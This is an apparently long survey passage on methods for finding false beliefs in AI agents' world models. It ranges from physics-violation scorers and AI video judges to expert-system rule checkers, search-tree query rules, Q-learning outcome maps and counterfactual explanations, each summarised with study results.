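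This answers only part of the objection. Raters who work at the same time can agree closely even if raters two years later would use the scale differently. They can also share a mistake, as people do about the strength of knots. In the same study, physics ratings correlated at 0.85 with ratings for the whole clip. Bad physics may lower people's opinion of the whole clip, or people may mark down the physics of clips they dislike for other reasons.

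*Physion-Eval* partly protects against drift in viewers' standards, because viewers judged real and faulty clips in the same session. If they became stricter in general, they would reject more of both. But the yes-or-no answers are as coarse as *PHYPROBE* says, because a clip in which an object slides slightly too far counts the same as one in which an object explodes in mid-air.

*PHYPROBE* proposes an automated scorer that gives each video a number for how badly it violates physics. A large video model that isn't changed during training turns the video into a list of features, and a much smaller network turns these into a score, s. Training combines three kinds of evidence:

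- **Comparisons.** For two videos A and B, the scorer learns to make 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))) match the probability that A is the worse one. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.
- **Ratings.** Where people have rated a video's errors, the scorer learns to come close to the rating, but large disagreements count for less than they would in an ordinary squared-error measure.
- **Fixed points.** Real videos should score about 0 and clearly impossible ones about 1, which is meant to keep the scale from drifting.

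The scorer beat earlier methods on most tests of choosing the worse of two videos. Its scores also correlated strongly with human ratings on one set of videos and moderately on another. But many of its training pairs contrast a real video with a generated one, so it could have learned in part to recognise generated video. It was also competitive at predicting which videos people prefer overall, despite having no training on such preferences. *PHYPROBE* suggests this is because physical errors and poor quality tend to occur together. If so, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the physics is wrong. *PHYPROBE* finds the same ambiguity in human ratings.

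### AI judges

Zhang and colleagues tested ten ordinary vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on the clips they had shown to untrained viewers. Using a model to check clips could save a developer a lot of time, but the best J was 0.19 on third-person clips and 0.10 on first-person clips. Unlike the models, people found errors easier to spot in the first-person clips.

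The AI judges' main failing was that they rarely flagged any clip as faulty. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones. Showing it more frames from each clip didn't help much, and on one set of third-person clips its J fell from 0.14 to 0.08 at ten frames per second instead of one. Letting GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reason for longer changed J by about 0.02 at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes images may lose brief visual details, which reasoning in words can't recover.

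When AI judges explained an error, they often got its time or cause wrong. In one clip, a block of ice sprays water for no reason and then grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead objected to a shadow error that wasn't there.

These results are for models from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Some of the weakness may also have come from the question Zhang and colleagues used, which was whether the behaviour in the video looked physically realistic. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct question about plausibility with a prompt that listed specific errors, such as objects passing through each other, vanishing, floating or moving without being touched. The second prompt also included an instruction to ignore whether the task in the clip succeeded. The study tested ten open-weight models on 439 generated clips of robots and used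 the AUC to score how well they told plausible clips from implausible ones.

Asking the specific question improved the scores of eight of the ten models. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.75 on clips whose description matched the starting image. Motion-tracking software also helped. One signal it often used was points on an object disappearing in the middle of the frame, a simple automatic test for object permanence.

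Pothiraj and colleagues had an AI model write a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each clip. The questions start with objects ("Are there two pillows?"), move on to actions (does the grabber let go of the ball?) and end with physics (do the pillows visibly compress when something lands on them?). If the answer to an earlier question is no, the system skips the questions that depend on it, because a judge can't assess how a ball falls if there is no ball.

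The AI models were much better at writing questions than at answering them. GPT-5.5's questions covered 99.6% of what was in a list written by people, but its answers agreed with people's on 88.4% of questions about objects and only 64.6% of questions about physics. It also tended to answer yes. In one clip of burning paper, smoke shoots out sideways like a flare, but the model described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke normally does. Because of this tendency, the 64.6% figure may overstate how well the model judges physics. If the correct answer were yes for 65% of the physics questions, a model that always answered yes would do just as well.

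When people answered the questions instead of the AI, the correlation between the final scores and separate human ratings of the clips rose from 0.48 to 0.80. For checking an agent's rollouts, it would have been sensible at the time to have an AI model write the questions and people answer them. An AI judge might do better if it received the agent's belief in words, because it wouldn't have to see the error in a video.

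### Errors that look right

Even a careful viewer can't see some errors, because a photograph doesn't show properties such as the weight of a box or the thickness of the tea in a pot. A clip can therefore be plausible for one kind of tea but wrong for the tea actually in the pot.

*PhysicsLENS* tests this with 30 prompts that state a hidden property. One describes a robot pouring tea as thick as molasses from an ordinary teapot. Others specify the weight of an object a robot pushes, the stretchiness of a material, or the surface of a table a robot wipes. Four video models produced 119 usable clips from these prompts. Annotators rated each clip from 1 to 4 for plausible physics and, separately, for whether it showed the stated property.

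They rated 47 clips as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of these (72%) showed little or no sign of the property. For example, all four models made the molasses-like tea pour the way ordinary tea would. Of the 28 clips that did show the property, 15 had implausible physics. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed put, but the robot's hand passed straight through it.

The 72% includes some clips that didn't contradict the property. One model, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34 clips counted as ignoring the property, and its robots often barely moved, so nothing happened that could have revealed it. The rating scale had no option for "not enough evidence". Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible clips ignored the property. Each clip received only one rating, from a member of the research team, so agreement between raters is unknown.

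AI judges had trouble with hidden properties even though the researchers told them both the property and the outcome to expect. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best judge of plausibility, had an AUC of only 0.57. Combining all ten judges with the movement measurements raised the AUC to 0.71, but rating each clip by the average for the video model that made it achieved 0.68. The combined system may therefore have learned mostly to tell good video models from bad ones.

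The delivery robot's false belief is an error of this kind, since a rollout with one slip looks normal. An overseer can catch it only if they know that this tile is dry and gives good grip, and if the tester asks whether a robot would slip on a tile like that.

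## What did builders of expert systems learn about finding errors in stored knowledge?

A reviewer who watches a clip has to infer the model's beliefs before judging whether they are right. Reviewers can skip this step if the beliefs are already written in a readable form. From the 1970s onwards, developers wrote knowledge in this form for *expert systems*, programs designed to give specialist advice. The knowledge is stored as rules that link conditions to a conclusion, such as "if a tile is smooth and wet, it is slippery". A program called the inference engine applies the rules to the facts of a case, and one rule's conclusion can satisfy another rule's condition.

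Most of these rules classify a situation or recommend an action instead of predicting the next state, so a set of them isn't quite a world model. But studying them is a good way to learn how hard it is to find false beliefs when nothing is hidden.

The work of writing the rules is called *knowledge engineering*. A specialist typically explains how they make decisions, and an engineer turns the explanation into rules. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes how errors get into the rules. The specialist's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. The specialist and the engineer may misunderstand each other because neither knows the other's field, and often nobody notices until the system gives bad advice. Someone may also mistype a rule.

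### Tracing bad advice back to a rule

Developers first looked for errors by running cases through their systems. MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised doctors on bacterial infections. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, its developers had run perhaps a hundred cases of blood infection by 1973 and revised the rules whenever they found a problem.

A program called TEIRESIAS made the revising easier. A specialist looked at MYCIN's diagnosis and, if it was wrong, used TEIRESIAS to track down the rules behind it and change, delete or add to them. Suppose the delivery robot used these two rules:

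1. If a tile is smooth, it is slippery.
2. If a tile on the route is slippery, take the detour.

An overseer who objects to the robot's detour around the dry tile would first trace it to rule 2. Rule 2 is sensible, so the overseer would next ask why the robot classified the tile as slippery and find rule 1, which should apply only to wet tiles. A neural network has no separate rules that an overseer could trace in this way.

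TEIRESIAS also summarised which conditions the existing rules used for each conclusion. If a new rule left out a condition that the summary included, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it. It might have caught the missing "wet" in rule 1 this way, but only if the robot's other rules about slipperiness mentioned water.

Tracing can begin only after someone notices a wrong conclusion, and Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test cases rarely guarantee that no errors remain. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that MYCIN had about 900 possible chains of rules, and that a real case would involve several of them. Preece also reports that for parts of ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system, an increase from 4 rules to 29 raised the minimum number of paths from 30 to 8,163.

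### Checking rules against one another

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Suwa and colleagues wrote a program that compared its rules with one another, so it needed neither test cases nor a working inference engine. It looked for four kinds of *anomaly*:

- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
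- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- *Missing rule*: a situation calls for a result, but no rule gives one.

The program grouped the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. It then listed every combination of values for the conditions used by any rule in the group, and worked out which rules applied to each.

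In one example, a developer had added one rule and deleted another from the group that sets the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a combination called CVP. The rules used three conditions. Each came down to two possible values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | Treatment cycle | First cycle after significant radiation? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
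| No | First | Yes | Rule 80 sets 250 mg per square metre of body surface; no problem |
| Yes | First | Yes | Rules 67 and 667 set the same dose: redundancy |
| No | First | No | Default rule 76 applies; no problem |
| Yes | First | No | Missing rule |
| No | Later | Yes | Default rule 76 applies; no problem |
| Yes | Later | Yes | Rules 69 and 600 set different doses: conflict |
| No | Later | No | Default rule 76 applies; no problem |
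| Yes | Later | No | Missing rule |

Rule 76 also fits the first row and would set a different dose there, but this isn't a conflict because ONCOCIN uses a default rule only when no ordinary rule applies. Both gaps concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose, and rule 76 doesn't cover them. The program could write out each missing rule's conditions in English, but it left the dose blank for a specialist to fill in.

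Suwa and colleagues ran the program regularly while building ONCOCIN. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually caused by a rule that had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table. Both specialists and engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules.

Every extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten conditions give 1,024 rows. A later checker called COVER therefore checked only combinations of conditions that the existing rules connected in some way. Preece points out that this can miss a gap if the developers never connected two conditions that belong together.

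### Why an anomaly is only a symptom

A program that checks whether every combination of conditions has a rule will also propose rules for pregnant men and alcoholic infants, which a medical system doesn't need. Suwa and colleagues consider conflict the only anomaly between two rules that is certain to be an error. Redundancy may be harmless until someone changes one of the two rules and forgets the other, but a system that adds up evidence will count the same evidence twice if it has two copies of a rule.

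Developers can prevent some false alarms by declaring that certain conditions can't occur together, and these declarations can also reveal errors. Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* gives an example from a NASA system for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit. One rule was meant to detect that the automatic attitude control had failed to correct a roll. It required the attitude control to be off and the gyroscope to be on. COVER had a declaration that these two conditions can't occur together, so it reported that the rule could never apply. The rule should have required the attitude control to be on.

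Even when an anomaly does come from an error, the obvious repair may be wrong. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, note that a redundant rule can be a sign of missing knowledge. Suppose the robot has these rules:

- If a tile is smooth and wet, it is slippery.
- If a tile is smooth, it is slippery.

A checker would report that the second rule makes the first unnecessary. But the second rule is false, perhaps because it lost a condition such as "and icy", so a developer who deleted the first rule would be left with only the false one.

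Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five completed systems that had passed their developers' tests and been delivered to users, and it still found real errors. The most useful checks, which also took the least computation, tested whether anything could satisfy each condition and whether anything used each conclusion. They can catch a rule that concludes someone is a "profesor" when every other rule refers to a "professor".

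Other reports were mostly false alarms. In a fault-diagnosis system for Bell Canada, COVER proposed a rule for when a user had replaced a fuse that hadn't blown and the voltages were still wrong. The system didn't need this rule because it would never ask a user to replace a working fuse. Some developers had deliberately put specific rules before general ones. COVER reported the specific rules as subsumed by the general ones because nobody had written down that the order mattered.

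### Seeded faults in a satellite-battery system

These examples don't show how many errors the checkers missed. To measure that, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet deliberately added faults to GIBUS, a system with 207 rules for monitoring the batteries that power low-orbit satellites when the Earth blocks the sun (*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, 1997). Draining a battery too far shortens its life and, in extreme cases, can destroy the satellite.

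The researchers used a debugged version of GIBUS as a reference and made three faulty copies of it, with 26, 26 and 25 faults. Different people chose the faults for each copy, without considering what the tools could detect.

The researchers then applied three tools to each copy. A consistency checker checked for problems such as duplicate rules, subsumed rules and illegal values. A completeness checker examined where each item of information appeared. For example, if an item that rules should infer appeared only in conditions, the rule that inferred it might be missing. A testing tool generated up to 38 cases, which were expected to use 46% of the rules. The researchers compared each copy's answers and reasoning on these cases with those of the reference version.

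| Type of fault | Seeded | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Testing | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute of an object | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong non-numerical value | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong, missing or extra conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
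| Deleted rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All faults | 77 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 55 |

The three tools (a completeness checker, a consistency checker and testing) together found 71% of the faults, though none found more than 39% on its own. The completeness checker found 13 faults that the other tools missed, testing found 10 and the consistency checker found 8. Exactly two tools found another 22, and all three found 2. If each tool had found faults independently of the others, they would have found about 56 together, almost exactly the 55 they did find. Combining these tools is much better than relying on several versions of a neural network, which tend to share the errors in their training data.

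However, all three tools were poor at finding wrong numbers. Suppose a rule should warn the operator when a battery is above 30°C, and someone changes the 30 to 35. The new rule contradicts nothing and leaves no gap. Only a test case between 30°C and 35°C would reveal the change. The testing tool picked its values at random, and a random temperature between 0°C and 50°C falls in that range one time in ten.

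Choosing values just above and below each threshold would work better. Preece describes a method that does this, with up to five tests per condition. But testing every combination for a rule with three conditions would take up to 125 tests, and someone would have to know the right answer to each.

A rule that gave the delivery robot's slip probability as 0.8 instead of 0.2 would pass both the consistency checker and the completeness checker. People watching a rollout also tend to miss wrong amounts, so human and automated checks are both weak at finding this kind of error.

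Running more tests didn't always reveal more faults either. In one of the copies, the largest set of test cases revealed fewer faults than a smaller set, and Preece and colleagues found no obvious reason.

Testing also took the most work. For each copy, the researchers spent two days analysing the test results, four hours on the completeness checker's results and two hours on the consistency checker's. Across the three copies, they found about four faults per day of analysis with testing, two per hour with the completeness checker and five per hour with the consistency checker. A consistency checker identifies the rule with the anomaly, whereas a wrong answer in a test may come from a rule many steps earlier.

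These figures don't include the time specialists would need to provide correct answers and identify impossible combinations, because the researchers took this information from the reference version. They also ignored any anomaly that appeared in both the reference version and a faulty copy, which removed false alarms that developers would otherwise have had to investigate. The study therefore provides hit rates but no false alarm rates, so J can't be calculated from it.

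### Tests, tools and human inspectors

In an earlier experiment, testing found more faults than a simple checker did. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* reviews this University of Minnesota study of a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. The researchers introduced faults during specification, design and final programming. The checker found 38%, 27% and 19% of them, respectively. Tests based on what the system was supposed to do found 75%, 92% and 62%, and tests chosen to exercise the system's different parts found 54%, 68% and 74%.

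The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible for a large one. The checker compared only pairs of rules, so it would have missed a contradiction arising from a chain of several rules. These differences probably explain much of why the results differed from those of the battery study, where the checkers did slightly better than testing.

Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the company SAIC, tested how well people find errors by reading rules, which neither study above measured. They used two expert systems from the nuclear industry. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* describes the three-day experiment. Twenty participants, ten for each system, learned methods for inspecting the rules and tracing them back to the system's requirements. Half worked only by hand, and the other half also received the results of automated checks.

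Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reports that people given results from an automated tool found nearly twice as many deliberately planted faults as people working by hand. They also took 18% less time and wrongly reported half as many faults. They found 59% of the faults with an existing tool and 69% with a simulated improvement on it. The people working by hand were trained and could read every rule, but these figures imply that they found roughly a third of the faults.

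The groups were small, and the 69% is what a better tool might achieve, since that tool didn't exist yet. Still, the result is discouraging for any plan to find an agent's false beliefs by having someone read a printout of them. Preece calls inspection the most common method and arguably the least reliable, because it amounts to proofreading. It would make sense to run automated checks first and give the results to the person reviewing the beliefs.

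### Consistent, complete and false

If someone doubled every dose in ONCOCIN's rules, the program's advice could kill patients. The rule checker would still produce the same report, because the same rules would agree or conflict and the same two gaps would remain.

A method that only compares stored beliefs with one another can show that at least one of two conflicting rules is wrong, but it can't show that rules are right because they agree. Preece wrote that such checkers "have no access to semantic knowledge about the real world". *Validating Underlying Knowledge* makes the same point with geometry. Flat geometry, not spherical, fits everyday observations, but long-distance navigation needs spherical geometry. A developer can't work out by logic alone which one a system needs. Even a proof that the system follows its model of the subject is worthless if the model is false.

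A tester needs information from outside the rule set to find a false rule that fits with all the others. The declaration about the attitude control and the gyroscope is a small example of such information. The simulated tool in the SAIC experiment also used extra engineering information about the two nuclear systems, which may be why it did better than the existing tool.

A more ambitious approach is to build a second, simpler model of the same subject and compare the two. Preece describes ScriptGen, which used its own knowledge of cancer treatment to generate simulated courses of treatment for testing ONCOCIN. Some were variations that should all have led to the same advice, so differences in ONCOCIN's advice pointed to an error. ScriptGen also explained the purpose of each test to help specialists judge ONCOCIN's answers. In an experiment, it found five of ten deliberately inserted errors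 that a specialist considered likely. It could miss an error when a redundant rule still gave the right answer.

Preece recommends using different specialists for the second model, assuming they will make different mistakes. That assumption may be reasonable for drug doses but is doubtful for everyday physics. If half of people think a parcel falls straight down from a moving robot, two people chosen at random will both believe it about a quarter of the time.

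### Readable models written by AI

Language models can now write explicit world models that people can read, which makes many of these methods useful again. One common form is a *planning domain*, a list of actions with the *preconditions* and *effects* of each. The preconditions are what must be true before the action, and the effects are what it changes. A planner can then use the list to find a series of actions that reaches a goal. The grid world in which an agent must fetch a key to open a door could include these two actions:

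| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up key | Agent is at the key | Agent is carrying the key |
| Open door | Agent is at the door and carrying the key | Door is open |

Suppose the language model left out the effect of picking up the key. "Open door" would have a precondition that no action could satisfy, and one of COVER's fastest checks would find this. The neural world model that Wang and colleagues trained had almost the same false belief, but the error was much harder to find in that model.

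The same check wouldn't catch the error if the description said the door stays open but the real door swings shut after a few seconds. Every precondition could still come true, and no two effects would conflict. A person reading the description might catch the error, but only if they knew that the real door swings shut.

Developers can also use a *plan validator*, a program that works through a plan one action at a time and reports any precondition that isn't met. They can pass its error messages back to the language model or have a person correct the description. But a validator checks the plan against the description and doesn't check whether the description is accurate. If the description wrongly requires a key for a door that is never locked, the validator will reject a plan to walk through without one, even though the plan would work.

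A language model can also write the world model as an ordinary computer program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Recordings from the environment then serve as test cases. The developer runs the program on each recorded state and action, compares its prediction with what happened, and asks the language model to fix the program wherever the two differ. The recordings bring in evidence from the world and supply correct answers that a specialist would otherwise have to provide.

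The recordings can only test the program on situations they contain, though. If every smooth tile in them was wet, a program that predicts slipping on smooth tiles and one that predicts slipping on wet tiles will both pass every test, because their predictions differ only for a smooth, dry tile. A tester can reduce this risk by finding the parts of the program that no recording has exercised and having people read those parts most carefully. However, this wouldn't reveal the problem with the smooth tiles, because the recordings did exercise that line.

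The delivery robot's own recordings wouldn't correct its slip probability either, because they contain no crossings of the tile. The tester would have to make the robot cross it repeatedly, since a single crossing is compatible with both probabilities.

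## Can people find an agent's false beliefs by inspecting its plans?

Some agents use a neural transition model to predict states that people can understand, such as the number of units each player has in a game. An overseer can't read the model the way they could read an expert system's human-written rules, but they can check its predictions one at a time.

### What an overseer can look at

Suppose an overseer wants to know why the delivery robot goes around the dry tile. A developer could show them four things:

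- *Behaviour*: recordings of the robot taking the detour.
- *A search tree*: the states the robot predicts for each series of actions it considers, including one in which it crosses the tile and slips.
- *An expected outcome*: a summary of what the robot expects to follow from an action, such as a slip in 80% of crossings.
- *A counterfactual state*: a slightly changed situation in which the robot would act differently, such as the same corridor with carpet on the tile.

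A search tree or an expected outcome contains the agent's prediction, so inspecting it can reveal a false belief about dynamics. The detour and the carpet show only that something about the tile matters to the robot, not whether the robot expects to slip.

### Looking for impossible states in a search tree

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built. The game has two lanes, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings there. The buildings produce units of three types (marines, immortals and banelings), which walk down the lane and fight without further instructions. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases.

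The agent chooses what to buy in four steps:

1. A learned ranker picks promising actions for both players.
2. A learned transition model predicts the state 30 seconds later for each pair of actions.
3. After two such rounds, a learned value function estimates the chance of winning from each predicted state.
4. The agent takes the action with the best result, assuming that the opponent replies as well as possible.

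A single decision can involve over 3,000 predicted states. But the search follows fixed rules, so a bad decision must come from one of the three learned parts. An overseer can therefore check individual predictions without following the whole calculation.

Five people who had developed the agent or its software spent about four hours examining games from a set of 13 that it had lost. Early decisions told them little, because the agent gave nearly every action the same chance of winning. They got further by looking just before the estimated chance of winning dropped, and at decisions where the estimates varied a lot between actions. They found several impossible predictions:

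- A base gained health, although damage in this game is permanent.
- The opponent had two immortals but no building that could produce them.
- The number of marines in one lane depended on what the players bought in the other.
- The agent's base had almost no health left, but the agent went on to predict another round and gave itself a chance of winning.

The team suspected gaps in the training data. For example, the agent's bases rarely had low health late in training, because by then the agent usually won.

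They then wrote a script to search six lost games for predictions that base health would rise. In four of them, the agent made this prediction at its last decision before losing. The script didn't cover any games the agent won, so this doesn't show that the error caused the losses.

### Turning one odd prediction into a test

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, developed the script into a general method, which they adapted from CHECKLIST, a way of testing language software. The user writes a *query rule* that describes something the agent's predictions should never, or almost never, contain. A program then searches all the stored trees for matches. There are three kinds of rule:

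| Kind of rule | What it checks | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Static state | One predicted state | There are immortals but no building to produce them |
| Transition | A predicted state and the state before it | A base gains health |
| Symmetry | A prediction and its mirror image | Swapping the two lanes changes the number of units |

To check a symmetry rule, the program swaps the lanes or the players in a recorded state, runs the transition model again, and compares the two predictions. This doesn't require knowing the true outcome, because both lanes follow the same rules. But a mismatch doesn't show which prediction is wrong, just as a conflict between two expert-system rules doesn't show which rule to fix.

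The user types a rule into the interface, and a bar chart shows how many predictions match it at each decision in the game. Clicking a bar opens the search tree for that decision, with the matching states in yellow. In one example, a base's health rises from 1,991 to 1,994. Such a small rise may not matter, so the developers also used a version of the rule that ignored rises of 5 points or less.

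They tried the method on one lost game, played by an agent that won 80% to 90% of the time. The game had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions:

| Impossible prediction | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's top base gains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision |
| The opponent's base loses health with no units to attack it | 6,311 | The first five decisions |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
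| Immortals exist without a building to produce them | 663 | Three decisions |
| Banelings exist without a building to produce them | 2 | One decision |

The opponent's top base healed itself in about a quarter of the predicted transitions. A person reading one tree could have noticed this error but not how common it was. The difference between immortals and banelings may come from the amount of training data. Banelings are cheaper, so the agent bought them more often in training and probably had more data about them.

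The agent still won most of its games, perhaps because many of its impossible predictions didn't change which action it chose. Lam and colleagues didn't measure which of these errors affected the agent's decisions.

### What newcomers to the game tested

They also gave the interface to seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules.

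They wrote 126 checks. The researchers judged 98 of them sound, meaning that any match must be an error. Another 12 described things that would usually be errors, such as an opponent's base staying undamaged when the agent has banelings and the opponent has bought no immortal buildings. The other 16 (13%) were based on misunderstandings of the game, so their matches wouldn't have indicated errors.

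The students came up with about two-thirds of the 110 usable rules themselves and adapted the rest from examples they had seen. One student wrote 41 usable rules, many of which checked whether numbers stayed within their limits. Another wrote only 13, but these covered 10 of the 15 types of error the researchers identified.

Nobody had planted errors in the agent, so the study gives no hit rate or list of errors the students missed, but the rules suggest what they would have missed. Of the 110 usable rules, 61 concerned causes, such as units that appear without a building. Another 22 concerned symmetry, 20 concerned values outside their possible range, and 7 concerned quantities that can only move in one direction. Only one rule was about which type of unit beats which. If the transition model halved the damage marines do to a base, every predicted state would still be possible, so most of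 these rules would not detect the error.

People watching rollouts also have trouble with errors of amount, and so do programs that check expert systems. The delivery robot's belief about the tile would be even harder to find in a tree like this one, because the Tug of War model predicts a single next state without its probability. A similar model for the robot would show either a slip or no slip. If the model did give probabilities, a tester could write a rule against slip rates above 30% on dry tiles, but would need to know the approximate true rate.

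The method also requires states that people can read, which rules out agents that plan in a latent space, such as the game-playing program MuZero. A developer could decode latent states into images, but overseers would then have to spot the errors by eye.

### Recording what an agent expects

Many agents don't build a search tree. In Q-learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the agent learns a *Q-value* for each action in each state. The Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then continues with the actions it rates highest.

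A Q-value doesn't show which future the agent expects. If the delivery robot expects crossing the tile to take 12 steps, it may believe that it slips 80% of the time and that each slip adds 10 steps (4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12). Or it may correctly believe that it slips 20% of the time but think that each slip adds 40 steps (4 + 0.2 × 40 = 12).

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use a similar example to prove that nobody can reliably recover an agent's expected future from its Q-values after training. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' proof that a capable agent's policy determines an approximate world model, because that proof concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. Their choices reveal much more than one set of Q-values does.

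Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected future during training. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, α sets the size of the update, and γ sets how much later rewards count. At the same time, the method updates an *intended-outcome map*, H:

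H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

The only difference is that 1(s, a) replaces the reward. This term is a list with an entry for every combination of state and action, which is 1 for the current combination and 0 for all the others. H(s, a) therefore comes to hold the agent's expected number of future visits to each combination, with later visits counting for less if γ is below 1.

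Multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. This holds exactly after every update if Q and H both start at zero and the agent stores them as tables. The map therefore shows the future that the Q-value is based on. For the delivery robot, the map for crossing the tile would show about 0.8 visits to the "slipped" state when the true figure is 0.2, so an overseer could see the size of the error directly.

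Yau and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of blackjack, in which a player takes cards to get as close as possible to 21 and loses by going over. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recordings. In one example, the player has 7 and the dealer shows a 5. No single card can take the player from 7 to more than 21, but the poorly trained agent's map showed a higher chance of eventually going over if the player took another card. This explained why that agent tended to stop taking cards too early. Someone watching it play would have seen that it stopped early, but not what it expected to happen if it continued.

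However, the map combines the environment dynamics with the agent's own later choices. An agent might expect to go over 21 because it is wrong about the cards or because it expects to keep drawing recklessly. To tell these apart, an overseer would have to look at what the agent expects to happen after each single card.

The method also has to run during training, so it can't explain an agent trained without it. If the agent uses a neural network instead of a table, the map may not match the Q-values exactly. Yau and colleagues say the method works best on small problems whose states are easy to draw. They tested it on blackjack, balancing a pole and driving a taxi around a grid, and they interpreted the maps themselves instead of testing whether other people could.

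### Situations in which the agent would act differently

Counterfactual states can help people find a flaw they can't see in an agent's behaviour. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens. The agents scored about equally well, but one couldn't see its own ship.

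Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied 20 screenshots, each shown next to a similar image in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. For half of the participants, a neural network generated this image by changing the screenshot as little as possible. The others saw the most similar real frame the researchers could find among 25 million recorded ones.

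| Changed version | Chose the faulty agent after the videos | Chose it after the screenshots | Also identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had identified the fault from the videos alone, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The drop from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly didn't help people choose. Those frames often differed from the original in many ways, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

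The generated images helped even though most of them were probably inaccurate. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) gave several agents images made by the same method, and the agents took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. The images may still have revealed the fault because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them.

The counterfactual states that Huber and colleagues' method generated produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time. The researchers asked people which object mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents that had learned different goals. People who saw the counterfactual states got 1.65 out of 3 right on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw none. But they were no better at choosing which agent to use for a given purpose, perhaps because that also requires knowing which strategy works best in Pac-Man.

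These studies concern what an agent can observe or what its goals are. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a false belief. They trained agents to make coffee in an unchanging simulated kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of coffee.

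All 70 participants saw videos of the failures and four snapshots from each. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent would have expected to see before taking the right action. A *reverse world model* produced these images. It learns from the agent's recordings in reverse order, so it predicts the state before an action instead of the one after.

Participants who saw the images identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't and about 6% for guessing. They also took no longer. The images helped least when the missing object wasn't part of the recipe. In those cases, participants identified the cause 27% of the time with the images and 3% without them.

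This is good evidence that people can find a mistaken expectation when they see it next to the real situation. They only had to judge how the expectation differed from reality, not whether it was plausible. But the agents were mainly wrong about where things were, not about how things behave.

### Confidence without accuracy

The participants who saw the expected images also reported more trust, although the agent had failed in every video. At least one item in the questionnaire referred to "the tool", so participants may have been rating the explanations rather than the agent. But other studies also show that people's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them.

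In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They gave 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
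|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
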